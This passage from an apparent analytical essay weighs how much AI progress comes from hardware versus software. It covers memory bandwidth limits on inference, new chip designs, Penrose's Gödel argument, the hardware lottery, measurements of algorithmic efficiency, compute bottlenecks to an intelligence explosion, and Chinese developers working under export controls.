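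Faster chips hardly help with a problem of this kind. There are $2^{132}$, or about $5 \times 10^{39}$, possible programs 132 bits long. If no method is faster than trying them all, January's 15 million H100s would take about 11.5 billion years at one FLOP per program, and each extra bit would double the time.

Michael Guerzhoy published a rebuttal the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He found that the proof assumes, without justification, that the learner must cope with any pattern of questions and answers, including ones built to be as hard as possible. The engineer only has to learn from human behaviour, which may be much more regular. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases. They would also have to allow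 for the tendencies of particular learning methods, such as the tendency towards simple answers that Goldblum and colleagues found in neural networks.

McCarthy had made a similar point in 2007 about theories of this kind. People can't solve all NP-complete problems (a closely related class) quickly, but they often solve particular ones far faster than the general methods guarantee, and an AI system only has to do as well as people.

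Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can obtain a human-like mind by learning from examples of behaviour, and they call existing systems "decoys", though they don't claim that thinking is impossible for a computer. A child isn't a clear counterexample, because evolution had already shaped the brain the child learns with. Language models are a bigger problem for the argument. The theorem requires only that responses be slightly more human-like than chance, and in ordinary written conversation the models easily exceed that. The models learned to do this mostly from text that people wrote, which is good evidence that at least this part of human behaviour is not a worst case for learning.

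## Are today's chips the obstacle?

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and FLOP counts leave out this step. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that fetching data from memory will soon bring progress to a halt. Dettmers works at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods that let language models run in less memory.

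He starts from the premise that computation is physical. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but data still have to be moved, and he says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. A chip's larger built-in memories use the same technology as its smaller ones and are slower only because they are further from the arithmetic circuits. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does $10^{19}$ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

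Dettmers thinks that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, stacked memory, and arithmetic on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Steady improvement in models takes exponentially more computation. By one estimate from 2020, cited in the magazine Asterisk, ten times the compute lowers a language model's prediction error by about 11%, so three such reductions take a thousand times the compute. Cheaper chips used to offset much of this increase, but Dettmers expected that to end, and in December 2025 he said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years". His conclusion about AGI also depends on defining it broadly enough to include physical work, for which he thinks training data are too expensive to collect.

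Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of their hardware. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also argued that models lag behind the hardware, because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips and the newest clusters had yet to produce any.

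### The memory bottleneck

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again. *FengHuang* (2025) found that Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when writing as when reading the prompt.

Take a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes (GB). The memory of an Nvidia H100 delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching all the weights takes

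$$\frac{140\ \text{GB}}{3{,}350\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.042\ \text{s}$$

or 42 milliseconds. Each weight then takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, which the chip can do in 0.14 milliseconds. It spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data, and the user gets 24 tokens a second. (A single H100 can't hold 140 GB, so a provider would split the weights over two or more. This shortens both times but doesn't change their ratio.)

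Serving many users at once helps a lot, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for everybody's next token. With about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as fetching the weights. But the model also stores intermediate results for every token in a user's conversation, and users can't share these. If each user's store takes up 1 GB, and the chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, the figures are:

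| Users at once | Fetching data (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0.14 | 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 51 | 4.2 | 590 | 20 |
| 300 | 131 | 42 | 2,280 | 7.6 |
| 3,000 | 937 | 420 | 3,200 | 1.1 |

Memory remains the limit however many users there are, because each extra user adds 0.30 milliseconds of fetching and only 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic. *SLIM* (2026) cites several studies that also found that users' stored context becomes the main bottleneck when a system serves many people at once.

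Reasoning models make this worse because they generate so much text. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning at 42 milliseconds each take seven minutes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory now limits the speed of these models more than arithmetic does, and that reasoning increases the imbalance. Today's chips are therefore least efficient at written reasoning, which is one of the methods that have helped transformers most because it freed them from the limits of a single pass.

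Software can reduce the problem. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts the 140 GB to 35 GB. A small model can also draft the next several tokens, which the large model then checks together, fetching its weights only once.

### The debate a year later

The worked case weakens one of Fu's points. With 30 users, the chip does arithmetic about 8% of the time, which is in the range he reports for running models, even though the example involves no careless programming. Low utilisation is therefore partly caused by the bottleneck Dettmers describes, and better software can recover only some of the unused capacity. In training, raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five. That gain can happen only once, and training compute for leading models has been growing by about that factor every year.

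Better software still achieved a lot in 2026. In April Nvidia reported that its GB300 racks were producing up to 2.7 times as many tokens as six months earlier on the same test, with the same hardware and power. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the November round of an industry test, software tuning alone increased training speed by about 20% on AMD's chips and 20 to 85% on Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that programmers made a new model run 110 times as fast on one AMD chip within 26 days. But it had started at 20 tokens a second, so the first version of the software must have been very poor.

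Dettmers's claim that chips peaked in 2018 looks wrong. Epoch AI found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. The GB300 offered about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, a chip from 2020. Lower precision doesn't explain this, because Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026. The cloud company CoreWeave trained one large model 2.7 times as fast on Rubin as on the same number of GB200 chips, and a smaller model 1.9 times as fast. The gain per dollar is unclear, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives price estimates from $5 million to $7.8 million for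 a single rack.

His claim about memory, which Epoch AI's measure ignores, is better supported. According to John Hennessy's January 2026 slides, *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the peak arithmetic speed of Google's AI chip, the TPU, rose 50-fold from version 2 to version 7, while its memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the stacked memory in AI chips became 35% more expensive for a given bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary computer memory had been getting cheaper.

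The argument about cost is also partly right. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and training compute grows fivefold, spending has to more than triple every year, unless developers train for longer or use their chips better. Spending can't grow that fast indefinitely, but this is a limit on budgets, and it would take effect more gradually than the wall Dettmers had in mind.

Fu's point about lagging models has held up better than his point about waste, although it is hard to test. The Colossus 2 cluster now combines 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* had forecast that new TPU clusters would make models about ten times larger possible by the end of 2026. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the year's progress came from bigger machines. But models clearly improved, with the best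 score on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness rising from below 1% in March to 81.2% in December. Shortly before that rise, Dettmers had suggested that progress might be reaching a plateau.

Dettmers's two-year forecast runs until December 2027, so it could still come true. But similar forecasts have a poor record. In an older comment, quoted in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, Dettmers had already predicted that computers would hit hard physical limits "within a couple of years". Soon after GPT-4 came out, Asterisk described a scenario in which slow memory delayed GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

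The market hasn't treated the machines as a burden either, though Dettmers had warned that they might become one if scaling slowed. In November Nvidia's finance chief said that customers were renewing rentals of older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, even though the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May (Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026)).

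### Moving the memory closer

Ma and Patterson want hardware designed around memory. Among other things, they propose stacking flash, the memory used in phones and memory cards, the way manufacturers already stack faster memory. A stack could hold 512 GB instead of 48 GB and read just as quickly, but repeated writing wears flash out, so it would suit a model's weights, which don't change in use, better than users' conversations. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, analysed systems that use flash for both and found that it would let fewer GPUs serve more users if manufacturers made it much more durable.

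Another option is to put small processors inside the memory chips. Samsung and others have built such devices, and Ma and Patterson estimate that they offer five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But programmers have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. Ma and Patterson prefer separate processors beside the memory, which gain less bandwidth but can work with pieces about a thousand times larger.

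Analogue chips go further and do the arithmetic in the memory itself. They store each weight as the conductance $G$ of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage $V$ produces a current $GV$, and currents that meet in a wire add up:

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

An analogue chip that stores a neural network's weights as conductances can do the network's multiplication and addition without fetching the weights. However, the components are noisy, their conductance drifts, and converting the results back into digital form takes energy. In 2023 IBM ran a speech recogniser with 45 million weights on five analogue chips, with nearly the accuracy of ordinary software. The 70-billion-weight model in the worked case is about 1,600 times larger.

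Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. Their artificial neurons send spikes and use little energy when nothing is happening. One of the largest such machines, Intel's Hala Point from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. That is still about 100,000 times as much power per synapse as the brain uses, though the machine can run faster than living neurons. In early results from 2025, a language model with 370 million weights ran on the same type of chip up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small GPU, using about half the energy. That is promising for a phone or a sensor, but nobody has trained a leading language model on analogue or neuromorphic hardware.

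### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested a more radical change, which was to stop separating software from hardware. In ordinary computers, that separation means any copy of a program behaves the same on any suitable machine, but it requires precise circuits that use a lot of power. Under Hinton's proposal, each cheap, imprecise analogue device would learn to use its own quirks, so its weights would be useless in any other device. He called this mortal computation because the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

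The usual training method won't work on such a device because it needs an exact description of the calculation to work backwards through it. Hinton therefore tried a method that runs only forwards. The network sees real examples and false ones, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. On handwritten digits, its error rate was about 1.4%, roughly the same as with ordinary training, but it was slower and did somewhat worse on harder images. He tested it in simulation on a conventional computer, so the experiment supports the learning method more than the hardware.

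Hinton later came to think that digital machines might have the better design. Thousands of identical copies of a model can learn from different data and combine what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Mortal computers, like people, would have to teach one another by example, which is far slower.

### Twenty watts

The usual argument for new hardware is energy use. Hennessy's slides list the brain at 20 watts and a data centre at 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. They also list one 16-bit multiplication at 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and one access to conventional off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. The gap between multiplication and memory access is smaller in AI chips, because their stacked memory uses about a quarter as much energy per access.

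But a data centre serves many people at once, so energy per word is a better comparison. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. In the worked case it would use 29 joules per token with one user and 0.3 joules with 300. A person who says two or three words a second uses about 8 joules of brain energy per word. By this rough measure, a chip serving 300 users needs less energy per word than a brain, while a chip serving one user needs much more. The comparison leaves out cooling and training, and a brain does much more than produce speech. The result also changes when the model reasons at length. Ten thousand tokens at 0.3 joules each use about 3,000 joules, enough to run a brain for two and a half minutes.

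### What a new chip could not change

All these designs affect the resources a computation needs. Any general-purpose computer can compute the same functions as any other, given enough time and memory, and it can imitate an analogue or neuromorphic chip as closely as anyone likes. For instance, the 70-billion-weight model could run from a flash card that reads 4 GB a second. Each token would take 35 seconds and a 10,000-token answer about four days, but the answer would be the same.

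In practice, speed can limit what a system can do. A robot that takes 35 seconds to notice a falling cup can't catch it, and a training run that needs a thousand years is impractical. Faster chips would fix both problems. But if a model fails at a task even with unlimited time, a chip that runs the same program faster will not help.

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding involves something no computer can do, at any speed. He relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules $F$ that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "the rules $F$ cannot prove this sentence". If $F$ could prove $G_F$, it would have proved something false. So $F$ can't prove $G_F$, which makes $G_F$ true.

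Penrose then supposes that a mathematician's reasoning follows some program $F$. The mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true, but $F$ can't prove it, so the reasoning doesn't follow $F$. Since this works for every $F$, he concludes that mathematical insight is not computable. He suggests that the brain uses an undiscovered physical process, connected with gravity and quantum mechanics, in tiny tubes inside its neurons. An ordinary quantum computer wouldn't be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate one, however slowly.

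The standard reply is that the mathematician can see that $G_F$ is true only by knowing that $F$ is consistent. Nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human brain, and people do contradict themselves. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his life's work on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent. So Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that people are computable and, like machines, can't verify their own consistency. The physics is doubtful too. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in these tubes would last about $10^{-13}$ seconds, far too briefly to affect a thought, though Penrose's supporters dispute his assumptions.

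Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis makes Penrose's view less relevant to what machines can achieve. If creative mathematics at that level doesn't need non-computable physics, it is hard to name a useful task that does. The proof doesn't refute Penrose, though, because a program can in principle find any proof that exists by searching long enough.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, that people often don't choose software and hardware separately, although asking which of them is the limit assumes that they do. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and not because it is better than its rivals.

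Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the central methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to them because they did calculations one after another. GPUs, developed for video games, do thousands in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later another group did similar work with a handful of GPUs. For two decades people could have concluded that neural networks were a bad idea, when what they mainly lacked was a suitable chip.

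Today's chips may also be shaping the transformer's competitors. A transformer can process every token of a training text at once, which suits a GPU, while a classic recurrent network has to take the tokens in order. Designers of newer recurrent networks such as Mamba made the state updates simple enough to run in parallel, but that simplicity gives those networks much the same theoretical limit as a transformer. The limit therefore comes partly from fitting the architecture to the chip. Hennessy similarly calls neural networks in general a crude model of neurons but "good for silicon". Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to physically optimal may likewise be true mainly of the machines that companies now build.

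Chip designers can lose the lottery too. Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept all their data in fast on-chip memory, but language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory, according to Ma and Patterson.

If Hooker is right, it is harder to test whether a better program on today's chips would fix a shortfall. Such a program may exist, but if it runs 50 times slower than a transformer at first, few researchers will develop it far enough to find out. Developing it may be getting easier, though. Fu said on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that AI agents can already help to write kernels, the low-level programs that make a network run fast on a particular chip, which he called the "final boss" of programming tasks. If agents can do the same for unfamiliar architectures, researchers will be able to test more of them properly on existing GPUs. Better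 kernels won't help a design whose basic operations suit GPUs badly, such as one with sparse, irregular connections like the brain's.

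## How much past progress came from software, and how much from hardware?

Hooker's hardware lottery is about ideas that had to wait for a suitable machine. Richard Sutton, who later co-wrote *The Era of Experience*, drew a broader conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to treat the computers they have as fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first. A few years later, far more computing power is available, and a method that can use it overtakes theirs. In chess, for example, Deep Blue won mainly by searching huge numbers of moves, not by imitating how grandmasters think.

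Hardware was not the only source of progress, because somebody also had to invent the general methods. A faster computer does not help an expert system that lacks the relevant rule. In his essay, Sutton was recommending one kind of software over another, the kind that keeps improving as computers do. If he is right, the value of a method depends on the machines that will run it, which makes it hard to divide the credit between software and hardware.

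The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from both software and hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in a yearly contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet's basic design and training method were both more than 20 years old. The main changes were the data, about 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and the hardware, two gaming graphics cards that could train the network in less than a week. The team also used some newer techniques, including simpler artificial neurons that learned faster.

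Software went on improving afterwards. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which later image classifiers matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. It also cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy used modern training techniques to cut the errors of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits by 60%, without making the network bigger. The researchers of 1989 therefore lacked ideas as well as computing power. Moravec would probably have replied that they needed faster machines to find those ideas.

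### Effective compute

To compare the two contributions, researchers convert software gains into hardware. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, they count it as a machine three times as large:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Take the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, a figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives, and suppose that efficiency triples every year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and after three years it has grown 3,375-fold, of which 125-fold is physical and 27-fold is software. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, and software's share is

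$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln 5} \approx 41\%$$

If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, software's share would be 59%. Researchers have defended both growth rates, so whether software or hardware contributed more depends on which estimate is used.

Hardware performance per dollar rose 49% a year, which accounts for only about a quarter of the fivefold yearly growth in physical compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came mostly from higher spending and longer training runs.

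### Measuring efficiency

Ho and colleagues worked from published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that somebody had tested on predicting the next word of standard texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better software acts like a bigger network and more data:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

$L$, $N$ and $D$ are the error, weights and training tokens as before, and $t$ is the time in years. The rates $a$ and $b$ measure how fast software improves. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which later work often rounds to three, compounded to about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts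 for 58% of the combined gain.

Ho and colleagues point out that nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate badly, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

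Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead. They undid a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap, and both figures are far below 22,000.

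Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. When the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the total gain is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, two changes account for 88% of it: the switch to transformers, and the discovery that developers should train smaller networks on more text for the same compute. But the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the runs of 2023 used about 100,000 times as much compute, so a small error in the slope of the trend would change the total a lot.

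Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data, which may matter more than anything they did test. Beren Millidge had argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, by training small models on different combinations of network designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data alone increased efficiency 12-fold, and better designs alone increased it 3.7-fold. Upgrading both increased it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. Patel and his co-author think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text as well as good text.

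Data count as software here, since better data improve a model on the same chips. But through its data, a model can also benefit from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability and needed only 3% of the teacher's training compute. If researchers count only the student's training, they record a more than 30-fold efficiency gain, even though the student couldn't have been trained without the teacher's larger run.

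This may help explain why small models have improved so much more than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would suggest. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on a broad exam fell 50-fold. However, physical compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance, and it grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model and the best late one. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold in a little over a year and a half, or about 3.5-fold a year.

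Most of these models came out before reasoning models became common. Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to measure because developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, so nobody has a reliable growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute, though they cost more to run. Counting everything after pretraining, Ho guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

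*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It uses thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones. In mathematics the limit kept rising, perhaps because programs can check the answers, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning.

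Running a trained model has become more efficient too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on PhD-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that drop to distillation.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
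|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small training runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Published results, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× |
| Inference, cited by Tadepalli | Prices of open models | 3.2× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores, 2022 to 2025 | 3.5× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including reinforcement learning | 10× |

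The rows measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. None covers harness improvements like those that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

If software gains depend on scale, even perfect measurements would not give a single figure for software's share of progress. Suppose that an old method has an error of $C^{-0.1}$ after training with $C$ units of compute, and a new one has an error of $C^{-0.15}$. The old method would need $C^{1.5}$ units to match the new one, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of $C^{0.5}$, which grows with scale.

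| Compute used | Error, old method | Error, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1× |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 10× |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 100× |

The share of progress credited to software can depend on whether the software or the hardware changed first. For example, a developer might go from an old method with 100 units of compute to a new method with 10,000 units, a result the old method would need a million units to match. Effective compute has then risen 10,000-fold. If the software changed first, it raised effective compute 10-fold and the bigger machine then raised it 1,000-fold, so software gets a quarter of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the machine changed first, each change raised effective compute 100-fold, so software gets half.

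Ho and colleagues also divided the credit with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages over the possible orders. In this example, software would get 37.5%. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show how far software would have got on the old machine.

The measured rate of software progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. A new method's efficiency relative to an old one can keep rising when a developer only buys more chips, without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues report that, as compute budgets grow, a recent type of transformer gains about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM but nothing over an ordinary transformer. Some of the software progress recorded in earlier studies may therefore have come from larger budgets.

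Studies can also err the other way, by crediting hardware with progress that depended on software. Patel and his co-author argue that work on network design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A study of efficiency would attribute the resulting growth to physical compute, although developers couldn't have used the extra chips without the software.

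### Could software advance on the same machines?

A simple comparison suggests that software can improve models without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. But by 2025 OpenAI's researchers had much larger machines for developing their methods, and larger models that could have supplied training data. It is harder to tell whether researchers could keep finding improvements if their total compute stopped growing.

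That depends on how well research effort can replace compute. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard formula that gives equal weight to compute $K$ and labour $L$, the amount of useful research is

$$F = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If research starts with one unit of each input and AI systems, say, multiply the labour by 100, research output rises about 30-fold when $\sigma$ is 2. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it, because ideas pile up faster than anyone can test them.

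Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee, which gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58 and implies that labour can easily replace compute. But models were also growing. If researchers have to test their ideas on nearly full-sized models, the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries, and the estimate drops to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour can't replace compute at all.

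The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The authors had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. Companies do behave as though experiments matter. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in a study of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or people.

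Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. They consider that an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, it would amount to only 9% for each of the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025. They conclude that in September 2026 AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating, though the effect seemed to be getting stronger.

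Tadepalli's model adds a second requirement. AI systems have to take over a growing share of research tasks and need less and less compute for each one, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Both happened fast enough in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this figure as a probability. The efficiency estimates in the table above are the largest source of uncertainty. His model also leaves out the compute for training and experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

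If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, researchers with fixed hardware might also fail to recognise the best new methods, which may look unremarkable on small machines. Better data could be a way around this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration but wouldn't stop it.

### Chinese developers under export controls

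Chinese companies look like a natural experiment in doing more with less hardware. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), this made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and developers turned to better software and models that need less compute. In early 2024, *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, in The Straits Times, cited industry insiders who said China was at least a year behind and might be falling further back. About a year later, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release, with less training compute.

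But the controls did not hold hardware fixed. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (November 2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. China also makes its own chips, though *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity in 2025 at 5.3% of Nvidia's.

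Distillation complicates the comparison further. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters investigation from November 2026, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times.

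The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate. At talks in July 2026, American officials warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft, and in September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and it is legal and common in other countries too.

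It is harder to establish how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. Epoch AI thinks rapid software progress helps explain how DeepSeek caught up so quickly, especially if the company relied heavily on distillation, but it also cites Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation isn't the only reason Chinese models have caught up. NDTV notes that the technique can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

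Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft. DeepSeek's modest advantage doesn't suggest that it had an exceptional secret method either. The data end in March 2025 and rely mainly on one exam, so they provide little evidence about newer Chinese models.

The Chinese record is good evidence that a developer with fewer chips can follow the leaders closely. It is much weaker evidence that such a developer could lead, because followers can use published methods and other people's models, both of which took large amounts of compute to develop. A better test would be whether a developer using only its own limited chips, and no outputs from stronger models, could reach a new level of ability first.
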